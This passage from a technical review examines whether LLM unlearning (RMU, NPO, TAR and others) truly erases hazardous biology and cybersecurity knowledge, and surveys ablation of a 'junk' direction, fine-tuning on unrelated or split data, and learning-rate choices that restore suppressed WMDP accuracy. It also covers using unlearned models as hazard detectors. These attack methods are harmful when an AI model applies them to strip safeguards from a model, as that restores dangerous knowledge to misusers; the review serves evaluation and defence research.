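where $v$ is a fixed vector and $c$ sets its size. Unlike RMU's own target, this one includes the whole of the original activation, so the training objective does not require the model to lose anything. With a random $v$, accuracy on the WMDP questions still fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. A vector associated with truthfulness worked almost as well, lowering WMDP accuracy to 28.2%.

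Unlearning can lower a model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions without changing its weights. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirecting Zephyr-7B's activations while it ran lowered its score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and kept its MMLU score within a point of the original. Switching off the intervention would restore the original model, so all of its knowledge must still be there, and a score near 25% is not by itself evidence of erasure.

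It is less clear whether any large vector would work. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, examined this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, many of which people can interpret. They suppressed biology answers in two small Gemma models by forcing biology-related features to large negative values whenever they activated. Setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect in their case study, so the suppression seems to come from adding the negative values rather than from removing the features.

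Farrell and colleagues then kept the same trigger but injected the vectors of randomly chosen features instead. This suppressed the answers just as well in gemma-2b-it, but it worked much less well in the newer gemma-2-2b-it and did more damage to ordinary text. So triggering an arbitrary vector is enough in some models, but in others the vector's direction matters too. These experiments imitate RMU, so they can't show how much of RMU's own effect depends on the direction.

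Their RMU version of gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% for the original model. A model that had never learned the biology might be expected to spread its guesses more evenly, so this one seems to be failing at the task of choosing an answer. Always choosing the same letter would score about 25%, the same as random guessing, if the right answers are spread evenly over the four options.

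### Replication on Llama-3-8B

Most of the results so far come from one model, Zephyr-7B. In 2026 an informal replication applied single-direction ablation to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. All were existing public models. The original scored 73.2% on the biology questions. Ablation produced a clear rise for four of the six:

| Unlearning method | Before ablation | After ablation | Gap recovered |
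|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant meant to withstand later training | 34.3 | 57.9 | 61% |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 64% |
| IDK-AP, which trains the model to reply "I don't know" | 34.9 | 42.1 | 19% |

For RMU, the formula gives

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{53.9 - 28.0}{73.2 - 28.0} = \frac{25.9}{45.2} \approx 57\% .$$

The other two models, made with GradDiff and with an ILU version of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery. The figure for the plain NPO model is hard to interpret because that model produced incoherent text whatever the prompt, even after its score had risen. The best results for NPO, IDK-AP and the two failures are also somewhat inflated, because the researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method on each model.

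In the replication, the researcher also removed a matched control direction and several random directions from the same models, and none of them produced a significant recovery. MMLU scores stayed flat, so ablation hadn't made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. Random directions are a fairly easy control to pass, though, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the junk direction. Removing it leaves nearly all of the junk in place. The random directions do show that the score doesn't rise after deleting just any direction.

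The same project tested whether unlearning is only a form of refusal. Earlier work had found that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The researcher could isolate such a direction cleanly only in the ILU-RMU model. Removing it cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but the biology score didn't rise, and the confidence interval ruled out any gain above 1.4 points. Removing the junk direction from the same model had raised the score by 23.6 points. In that model, at least, refusal and unlearning are separate mechanisms.

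Ablation can also undo methods that train a model to give a polite reply instead of gibberish. LUNAR retrains a single weight matrix so that the model responds to questions about forgotten material with answers like "I don't know". Another informal experiment applied LUNAR to Llama-2-7B with a set of invented legal contracts. The change to the matrix lay almost entirely along one direction, and removing that direction restored the correct answer every time.

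Without the original weights, the experimenter found nearly the same direction by comparing activations on questions the model refused with those on questions it answered. Removing half of the component along this direction raised accuracy from about 5% to 45%. Removing more or less than half gave garbled text or plausible but wrong answers. The contracts are a much narrower body of knowledge than virology, so the full recovery may not carry over to WMDP.

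### Whether the recovered answers are genuine

A model can choose the right letter without being able to explain the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) summarises a long-standing criticism that multiple-choice tests mainly measure the ability to rank or check the options. Models can score many points through shortcuts, and they score lower when they have to produce the answer themselves. Someone trying to misuse an auditor would need it to produce answers.

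The Llama-3 replication checked this on a small sample. The researcher had the RMU and ILU-RMU models explain their choices on questions whose answers had changed after ablation, and sorted the explanations by hand. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In another 23% of cases for RMU and 10% for ILU-RMU, the model picked the right letter but its explanation gave no support for it. The remaining explanations contradicted the chosen answer or made no sense.

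Lucky guesses account for part of this. Suppose that the RMU model after ablation knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance each time. Its accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.539 ,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.385$. About 38.5% of its answers would come from knowledge and 15.4% from luck, so 29% of its correct answers would be lucky. The share without supporting reasoning was 60%, about twice as high.

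Part of the remainder comes from the state of the unlearned models. When the two models answered a question correctly both before and after ablation, their reasoning supported the answer only 60 to 63% of the time. The altered models gave contradictory explanations in 30 to 43% of cases, compared with about 7% for the original Llama-3 model. So a model may recover a fact after ablation but still explain it badly. These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the grading was not systematic, but benchmark recovery clearly overstates usable recovery here.

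After ablation, Zephyr-7B answered the question about oseltamivir fluently but wrongly claimed that no resistance mutation was known. A Gemma-2-2B model, asked why some modern strains of tuberculosis are more virulent than older ones, replied that they are more likely to cause disease, which restates the question. Neither answer would help an attacker. But poor answers offer little protection, because the original models also make mistakes and someone who can run a model many times can discard bad answers.

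### The shallow and deep parts of RMU

Arditi and Chughtai described RMU as having a shallow part, the junk that ablation removes, and a deep part, whatever keeps the score below the original model's once the junk is gone. RMU's training changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream but not what activates them. To explain the deep part, they suggested that neurons that respond to hazardous text may start writing junk in place of the useful information they wrote before, so removing the junk would not restore that information. Their preliminary attempts to check this were inconclusive.

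The most detailed breakdown comes from an undergraduate thesis on Gemma-2-2B, which duahaulaplanh (2026) summarises in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*. The thesis treats the total loss of accuracy as the sum of an indirect effect, which passes through the junk direction, and a direct effect, which doesn't:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{unlearned}})}_{\text{indirect, or shallow}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{ablated}})}_{\text{direct, or deep}} .$$

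On the biology questions, the original model scored 58.8%, the RMU version 25.6%, and the RMU version with one direction removed 50.6%. Of the 33.2 points lost to RMU, 25.0 were therefore shallow, because removing the direction recovered them, and the other 8.2 were deep. The thesis reports a recovery of 74.2%, but its accuracies give about 75%. Removing a random direction of the same length, perpendicular to the junk direction, left the score at 25.2%.

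The recovery on cybersecurity was 65.8%, but Gemma-2-2B scored only 34.9% on that subject before unlearning and lost about eight points. Because the loss was so small, the apparent difference in recovery between the two subjects means little.

To choose a direction, duahaulaplanh also ran the test in reverse, adding candidate directions to the original model and checking whether its activations came to resemble those that precede gibberish. The chosen direction, which passed this test, was an average of the biology and cybersecurity directions. Those two had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, which duahaulaplanh takes as evidence of a single shared mechanism. The similarity may not support this conclusion, since any two of RMU's usual random vectors already have a cosine of about 0.75. If the thesis used such vectors, the two directions would be similar even if the model used separate mechanisms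 for the two subjects.

Nobody has measured the deep part directly. It is whatever a given ablation fails to restore, so a better ablation makes it smaller. On Zephyr-7B, removing a single direction left about 30% of the biology gap, which would count as deep unlearning. Removing a direction at each layer, as Łucki and colleagues did, left none of the gap. Most of the apparent deep part in that model was therefore probably junk that one direction couldn't capture, rather than missing knowledge. It is unclear whether the same holds for Gemma-2-2B, where the thesis removed only one direction at a time, or for Llama-3-8B. In the thesis, removing one more feature after the junk direction raised the biology score by 1.1 points, which suggests that a little of the remainder was recoverable there too.

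Multiple-choice scores could also hide damage. An RMU model that regains all its lost accuracy might still have lost details it needs for a full answer, as Llama-3's weak explanations suggest. No one seems to have systematically compared Zephyr-7B's written answers before unlearning with its answers after unlearning and per-layer ablation.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that other unlearning methods also change a model's activations mostly along a few directions. Xiao and colleagues ranked the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set by how much the activations vary along each one. Several unlearning losses moved the activations mostly along the few highest-ranked directions and left the many minor ones nearly unchanged. However, the study measured how far the activations moved, not how much knowledge each direction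 carried, so it doesn't establish whether the forgotten facts survive in the minor directions.

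## Experiments that fine-tune the unlearned model

Direction ablation works only if the researcher removes the right directions. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of texts, doesn't require knowing where the suppression is, because training finds a change that undoes it. But training can also teach the model something new, so the most informative experiments fine-tune an unlearned model on texts that don't contain the forgotten facts. If the model then answers questions about those facts correctly again, its weights must still have held them. On Zephyr-7B, ten such texts recovered 92% of the biology accuracy lost to RMU. Developers have since proposed methods meant to resist fine-tuning, but in independent tests none seems to have resisted it for more than several hundred training steps.

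Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of information. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Call the answer $Y$, the weights after the original training $\theta$, and the weights after unlearning $U(\theta)$. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0 ,$$

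where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different. Now fine-tune the model on texts that reveal nothing about $Y$, even in combination with the weights. Processing can't create information, so

$$I(\text{fine-tuned weights};\,Y) \le I(U(\theta);\,Y) .$$

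If the fine-tuned model reliably gives the right answer, the unlearned weights must already have contained it. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the fact is gone, because a different training run might have recovered it.

### Recovery from ten unrelated texts

Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning an RMU model on the whole forget set restores its hazardous knowledge. That result is ambiguous because the model could have relearned the facts from the biology forget set, which consists of the papers the WMDP questions are based on. Łucki and colleagues therefore fine-tuned on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them.

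The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%. The gap recovered is calculated from the other figures.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before fine-tuning | After 10 retain-set samples | Gap recovered | After 5 forget-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% | 47.4 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% | 57.3 |

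Fine-tuning on the ten retain-set samples lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 samples restored the original accuracy of all three models. For the RMU model, the ten samples raised the score by the equivalent of about 400 more correct answers. Ten texts from outside the forget set could hardly have taught it that many specialised facts.

The result with 1,000 samples is slightly weaker evidence because the retain set may include general biology, and enough of that could help a model narrow down the options. General biology may also be especially good at undoing RMU. An RMU model tends to disrupt harmless biology as well as hazardous biology, so training it to predict ordinary biology text directly rewards it for adding less junk. Łucki and colleagues did not test this explanation.

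### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

The researcher who ran the 2026 ablation experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also fine-tuned the same six unlearned models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that seem unlikely to teach a model any virology. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

| Unlearning method | Biology, before → after | Gap recovered | MMLU, before → after |
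|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 → 57.1 |

RMU again lost almost all of its effect when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Removing one direction from the same model's activations had recovered only 57% of the gap, which left open whether the rest of the knowledge was gone. Most of the rest was evidently still in the model, since the fine-tuning brought it back.

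The GradDiff figure doesn't support the same conclusion. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set, and here it damaged the model so badly that it scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Fine-tuning raised the MMLU score by 30 points and the biology score by 28, so the model may just have regained the ability to answer questions. The NPO-ILU model wrote incoherent text, and its higher score may only reflect a change in which answer letter it picks most often.

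ILU was designed to withstand later training, and it reduced RMU's recovery from 92% to 61%. IDK-AP resisted fine-tuning best. It may have removed more knowledge than the other methods, but the model's MMLU score was low to begin with and fell further, so the model may also have become bad at multiple-choice questions in general. Neither the results from one training set nor ablation, which recovered only 19% of IDK-AP's gap, are enough to decide between these explanations.

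### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Unrelated text may be a poor tool for reversing some methods. Training on the forgotten facts themselves is more powerful, but then the model may simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger get around this by dividing the facts. They collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and randomly split them into a group $T$ for training and a group $V$ for testing. The procedure is then:

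1. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts, $T$ and $V$ together.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ only.
3. Test it on $V$.

If the unlearning method has hidden all the facts behind a common mechanism, training on $T$ should also weaken that mechanism for $V$. If it has erased them, nothing in $T$ can supply the answers to $V$. The model could improve on $T$ by relearning those facts, but improvement on $V$ would reflect only the recovery of hidden facts.

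The design depends on the facts being independent, but some WMDP questions rely on the same piece of information, and others test a skill, such as working out what a program prints. Deeb and Roger removed these with an aggressive filter, which cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. They divided the rest into five groups of 157, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They built similar datasets from the years of twentieth-century events, from MMLU subjects that share little information, and from random birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model.

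Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods. These were RMU, GradDiff, and training the model on incorrect answers. To summarise the results, Deeb and Roger calculate

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T} .$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method and every dataset, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The same test also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. Making RMU much stronger didn't prevent this recovery. On the questions about years, accuracy on $V$ stayed high after retraining even when unlearning had been so strong that accuracy on the retain set had fallen to chance.

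The recovery rate makes an attack look more successful than the share of the gap recovered does, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 28%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which recovers 78% of the gap between the two models. A model that guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of 42%. The scores are also uncertain by up to 5.5 points because each test group is small.

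Deeb and Roger then checked that the method detects knowledge that is certainly present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, until the model answered 98% correctly. Next they ran the unlearning on the second half alone, leaving the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. The retain set consisted of other people's random birthdays, so the unlearning had to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 32%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

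The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact separately, for instance in a different layer, exposing the facts in $T$ might not expose those in $V$. The test also doesn't suit skills, because practising one programming problem helps with the next. Much of what makes a model dangerous in cybersecurity is skill, so the 88% figure covers only part of the concern there.

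### Answer format and general competence

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that fine-tuning may put information into a model that the tester then mistakes for knowledge that survived unlearning. They turned TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used them to fine-tune Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU. After training on as few as 100 questions, the model did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen. It couldn't have known anything about these invented authors beforehand, so the questions must contain patterns that give away some of the answers.

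Random birth years shouldn't contain such patterns, and Deeb and Roger checked this by fine-tuning on $T$ a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, then testing it on $V$. Its best score across many training settings was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Practice with the format and lucky guessing therefore add at most about six points on this dataset, whereas the unlearned models regained nearly all their accuracy. For WMDP, the recovery rate partly accounts for such gains because the original model gets the same training and would also benefit if that training taught only the format.

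*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a more direct control for WMDP by fine-tuning both the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on retain data. The RMU model's score on the cybersecurity questions rose from 27.0% to 42.4%, while the original's fell from 44.6% to 43.0%, so the training evidently taught the original nothing useful for these questions. The RMU model's MMLU score barely changed (57.4% before, 57.7% after), so its general competence hadn't improved either.

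Before the fine-tuning on mathematics, the RMU version of Llama-3-8B scored 62.5% on MMLU, which has four options per question, like WMDP. It could already answer questions in this format and did badly only on the hazardous ones, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain its 28% score on WMDP's biology questions.

When unlearning has badly damaged a model, fine-tuning can raise its score by repairing its general ability rather than by recovering the unlearned knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same relearning attack to many unlearned versions of four models. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU regained 27.8 points from near chance. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, appeared to regain 16.5 points, but the model's general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Models that unlearning had hardly changed gained essentially nothing,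 which suggests that the attack itself added little knowledge.

Feng and colleagues' other criticism is stronger. They scored the models both by which answer letter had the highest probability and by which answer text did. After fine-tuning, accuracy by letter tended to return to its original level, but accuracy by text recovered less, especially for NPO. The NPO figures may therefore overstate how much usable knowledge comes back. Similarly, correct letters recovered after ablation often came without supporting reasoning. The criticism weakens the RMU results less, although recovering 92% of the gap doesn't show that a model has regained 92% of its expertise.

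### Methods that aim to resist relearning

Several newer unlearning methods are designed to make recovering the knowledge by fine-tuning slow or impossible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares developers' claims about these methods with other researchers' findings. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In tests by other teams, the best methods withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step usually processes several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the outside results still look much worse.

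Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran one of these outside tests in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP biology questions at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. Most runs seem to have ended when accuracy passed about 60% or after 510 steps, whichever came first. The table gives the average number of steps, with the final accuracy in brackets for the lowest learning rate.

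| Method | Accuracy at start | Steps at rate $10^{-6}$ | Steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Steps at $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 (60.7) | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 (55.8) | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 510 (46.8) | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510 (50.6) | 66 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | 510 (45.6) | 73 | 43 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 510 (44.4) | 223 | 70 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 (30.7) | 126 | 66 |

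RepNoise, NPO-SAM and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) are meant to survive fine-tuning. TAR gave the strongest result. At the lowest learning rate, accuracy rose by less than two points over all 510 steps. But an attacker can choose the learning rate, and at $10^{-5}$ its protection lasted only about 66 steps. RepNoise did no better than plain RMU at the two higher rates. Deeb and Roger had also broken RepNoise, using their split of the facts and an extensive search over training settings.

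Some of the gain may come from new learning or practice with the question format, because the fine-tuning used WMDP biology questions. The table measures how quickly someone can make the model answer the questions, not how much knowledge was left in it. That speed also matters to the owners of an auditor.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was erased. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate this with their method SpecDef, which rescales parts of certain weight matrices by a large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the rescaling. The model's outputs stay the same, so SpecDef removes no knowledge, but it increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. If $L$ is the largest curvature, the largest safe learning rate is roughly $1/L$, so a large enough $L$ forces training steps too small to have any effect. An attacker who understands SpecDef can restore fast training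 by making the model somewhat larger.

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge survived either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which the weights contain no information about the removed data, but a single training step on that data restores it. The number of steps needed to relearn is therefore a poor measure of remaining knowledge unless it is compared with the number for a model that never learned the material. Recovery of facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, as in Deeb and Roger's design, is better evidence that knowledge survived.

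In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared an unlearned model with one that had never learned the removed material, though both were small. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the model that had originally been trained on Korean learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned something is evidently not enough to remove that knowledge from its weights.

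Training a new model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning first and distilling afterwards, so that the new model copies the suppressed behaviour but never receives the old weights. Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, and their cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N ,$$

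where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. On the language task and a similar one in arithmetic, the strongest version resisted 500 steps of relearning about as well as a data-filtered model, at 60–80% of the cost of retraining.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, so the starting weights were the unlearned ones shrunk by a quarter. UNDO slowed relearning in all their WMDP tests, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving MMLU. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. That may be right, but nobody seems to have shown that more distillation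 would close the gap on WMDP. The tests were also run by UNDO's own developers.

Three other recent claims also rest on the developers' own tests. Xiao and colleagues tested MCU, which targets the minor directions in the activations that other methods leave alone. Using Deeb and Roger's split, they report markedly lower cybersecurity accuracy after the attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a component called UMU to existing methods. With RMU on Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced recovery after both hazardous and harmless fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) claims that its addition to NPO prevents the recovery seen with plain NPO on Zephyr-7B. These claims need outside tests before anyone relies on them, given how RepNoise and TAR fared once other teams chose the training settings.

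Some developers no longer try to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that its method, K-FADE, doesn't resist full fine-tuning, but that the same change to the weights can be applied again afterwards. This would help an auditor's owners update it, but it wouldn't stop a thief from fine-tuning a stolen copy. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead suppress the knowledge during initial training. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting it. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. This is the largest resistance reported here, but the experiment tested medical knowledge rather than hazardous knowledge, and the method requires training the model from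 scratch.

### Why fine-tuning succeeds where probes fail

Łucki and colleagues ran the logit lens and the fine-tuning on the same published RMU model. Neither the logit lens nor other researchers' linear probes had recovered much from it. So the answers aren't linearly readable in the model's activations, but a small correction to its weights is enough to make it produce them.

One would expect this if junk from the early layers stops the later ones from retrieving facts that the weights still hold, and fine-tuning makes retrieval work again. If so, the probes that failed on the RMU model should work once it is fine-tuned on mathematics, as they did on the ELM models after fine-tuning on the Hindi text. That experiment would take little compute.

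## Measurements of how unlearned models react to hazardous text

The junk that stops an RMU model from answering questions about dangerous viruses might also serve as an alarm, because a lot of it appears when the model reads hazardous text and little when it reads general text. An unlearned model used as an auditor might then flag a document about enhancing a virus even though it couldn't answer questions about the subject. Measurements on several models partly support this idea. RMU models react much more strongly to hazardous questions than to general ones, but they also react to harmless virology, sometimes just as strongly as to hazardous questions.

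The argument for using an unlearned model as a hazard alarm starts with RMU's two losses, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. The same weights can satisfy both only by distinguishing forget-set text from retain-set text, so the amount of junk the model produces shows how it classified the text.

This argument does not depend on the model retaining the hazardous facts. A model that had lost them could still add junk whenever it processed text about viruses. In principle, an auditor could therefore recognise hazards without anyone being able to recover the facts, which is what the two governments want.

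But the argument implies only that the model separates the forget set from the retain set, whether or not the forget set is hazardous. Li and colleagues also ran RMU with physics textbooks as the forget set, and scores on physics questions fell. A model trained that way would presumably flag physics homework as hazardous. Even their biology material isn't purely dangerous, because they included research on viral vectors despite its significant benefits for gene therapy.

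### A detector built from the junk direction

The simplest detector measures how far the activations at the trained layer $\ell$ point along the junk direction $\hat{u}$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_\ell(t)\cdot\hat{u},$$

and the detector flags the text if $s(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$. If training had satisfied both losses perfectly, with $\hat{u} = u$, every forget-set text would score exactly $c$. A retain-set text would score whatever it scored in the original model. Any threshold between the two would separate them without error. Real training stops well short of that, so the scores may overlap.

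The owners would therefore choose $\tau$ using labelled texts from outside both sets. They would measure the detection rate (the share of hazardous texts above $\tau$) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts above $\tau$). Raising $\tau$ lowers both. The usual summary across all thresholds is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

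This detector needs only the unlearned model. Whoever ran RMU already has $u$, so they don't need to estimate the direction by comparing activations with the original model's, as the ablation experiments did. Averaging would dilute a single hazardous paragraph in a long document. Scoring each passage separately and taking the highest score would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

None of the studies discussed here reports error rates for this detector. The closest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who tracked the length of Yi-34B's activations during RMU training. The length rose sharply on the forget set but stayed close to the original model's on general biology papers and ordinary programming text, neither of which they had used in the losses. The reaction evidently doesn't extend to all scientific papers or all code.

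That measurement is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. The hazardous texts were the ones used in RMU training, so the measurement doesn't show how the model reacts to new hazardous papers. The team had also used keywords to exclude biosecurity topics from the general biology papers, which probably removed most of the harmless virology that an auditor would likely confuse with hazardous work.

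### The features behind the junk direction

If a text's subject sets off the alarm, the model's internal features for that subject should help produce the junk. In Gemma-2-2B, duahaulaplanh used sparse autoencoders to find which features contribute most to the junk direction. The direction was associated with generic features in the original model, such as C++ memory management and statistical terms, and with features for infectious diseases and medical imaging in the RMU model.

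RMU seems to have connected the model's existing features to junk output, as expected of a method that doesn't change what activates each neuron. The alarm would then distinguish hazardous text from harmless text only as well as the features in the early layers allow. A feature for infectious disease is relevant to both a paper on enhancing influenza and a leaflet about flu vaccines. Medical imaging has no obvious connection to weapons.

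The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, so one projection might detect both subjects. But it would be bad at distinguishing between them.

duahaulaplanh also trained linear probes on the RMU model's activations, using 1,000 WMDP questions and 1,000 general instructions. The best probe, at layer 12, had an AUC above 0.7. However, its labels came from a language model that judged whether each reply was incoherent, so the probe predicts gibberish and not hazard. A probe for hazard might have done much better on these prompts, since WMDP questions look very different from general instructions. The modest AUC suggests either that the labels were noisy or that the replies to hazardous questions were often coherent enough to pass.

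### Changes in the model's answers

An observer without access to the activations could look for the alarm in the model's replies. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, gave Yi-34B and its RMU version 3,000 questions from WMDP and 3,000 from MMLU. They then measured the perplexity of the replies under GPT-2, a small, older language model. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish usually is:

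$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right).$$

The two models' perplexity distributions differed clearly on the WMDP questions but were indistinguishable on the MMLU questions. This pattern fits the alarm argument, but it doesn't rule out false alarms on related subjects. Virology and computer security are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so even a strong reaction to both would barely affect the overall distribution.

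Chen and colleagues also measured the entropy of the models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model puts most of the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The table gives the averages. It omits the NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B because the published values for that version are identical to the original model's, which may be a mistake.

| Model | Questions | Original | RMU | NPO |
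|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | 1.96 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| | MMLU | 3.37 | 3.48 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP | 4.43 | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| | MMLU | 5.56 | 5.81 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP | 3.65 | 5.57 | |
| | MMLU | 4.11 | 4.57 | |
| Yi-34B | WMDP | 1.84 | 4.21 | 0.47 |
| | MMLU | 1.89 | 2.07 | 5.97 |

RMU raised entropy by between 1.9 and 2.9 on WMDP questions but by less than 0.5 on MMLU questions. This difference is much less useful to someone who has only the unlearned model. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B has an average entropy of 3.88 on hazardous questions and 3.48 on general ones, so a fixed threshold would probably misclassify many questions. Comparing each reply with the original model's would help, but unlike the projection detector, it would require the owners to keep the original model, which still has the dangerous knowledge.

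The main experiment by Chen and colleagues tested whether an outsider can tell that a model has undergone unlearning. They trained classifiers on replies from an original model and its unlearned version, half to WMDP questions and half to MMLU questions. They then tested the classifiers on replies to 355 new questions from each set and from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The table gives accuracy in per cent for RMU models when the classifier was given only the text of the reply, compared with 50% for random guessing.

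| Model | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

Classifiers that used the final activations instead of the text were at least 98% accurate on all three sets. This accuracy measures how well they identify which model wrote a reply, not how well they detect dangerous questions. High accuracy on MMLU slightly weakens the case for the alarm, because it means that RMU also changes how the model handles unrelated questions. These changes may still be harmless for detection if they don't resemble the junk that the model produces on hazardous questions.

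One of their side experiments is closer to what an auditor would need. They trained the text classifier only on replies to WMDP questions. For Zephyr-7B, it was 97.2% accurate on new WMDP questions but only 51.6% accurate on MMLU. Perhaps the classifier learned to recognise broken text, and the replies to MMLU questions contained none. If so, its "unlearned" label would work as a hazard flag. But a classifier that labelled every MMLU reply "unlearned" would also score about 50%, and the published accuracies don't distinguish these cases.

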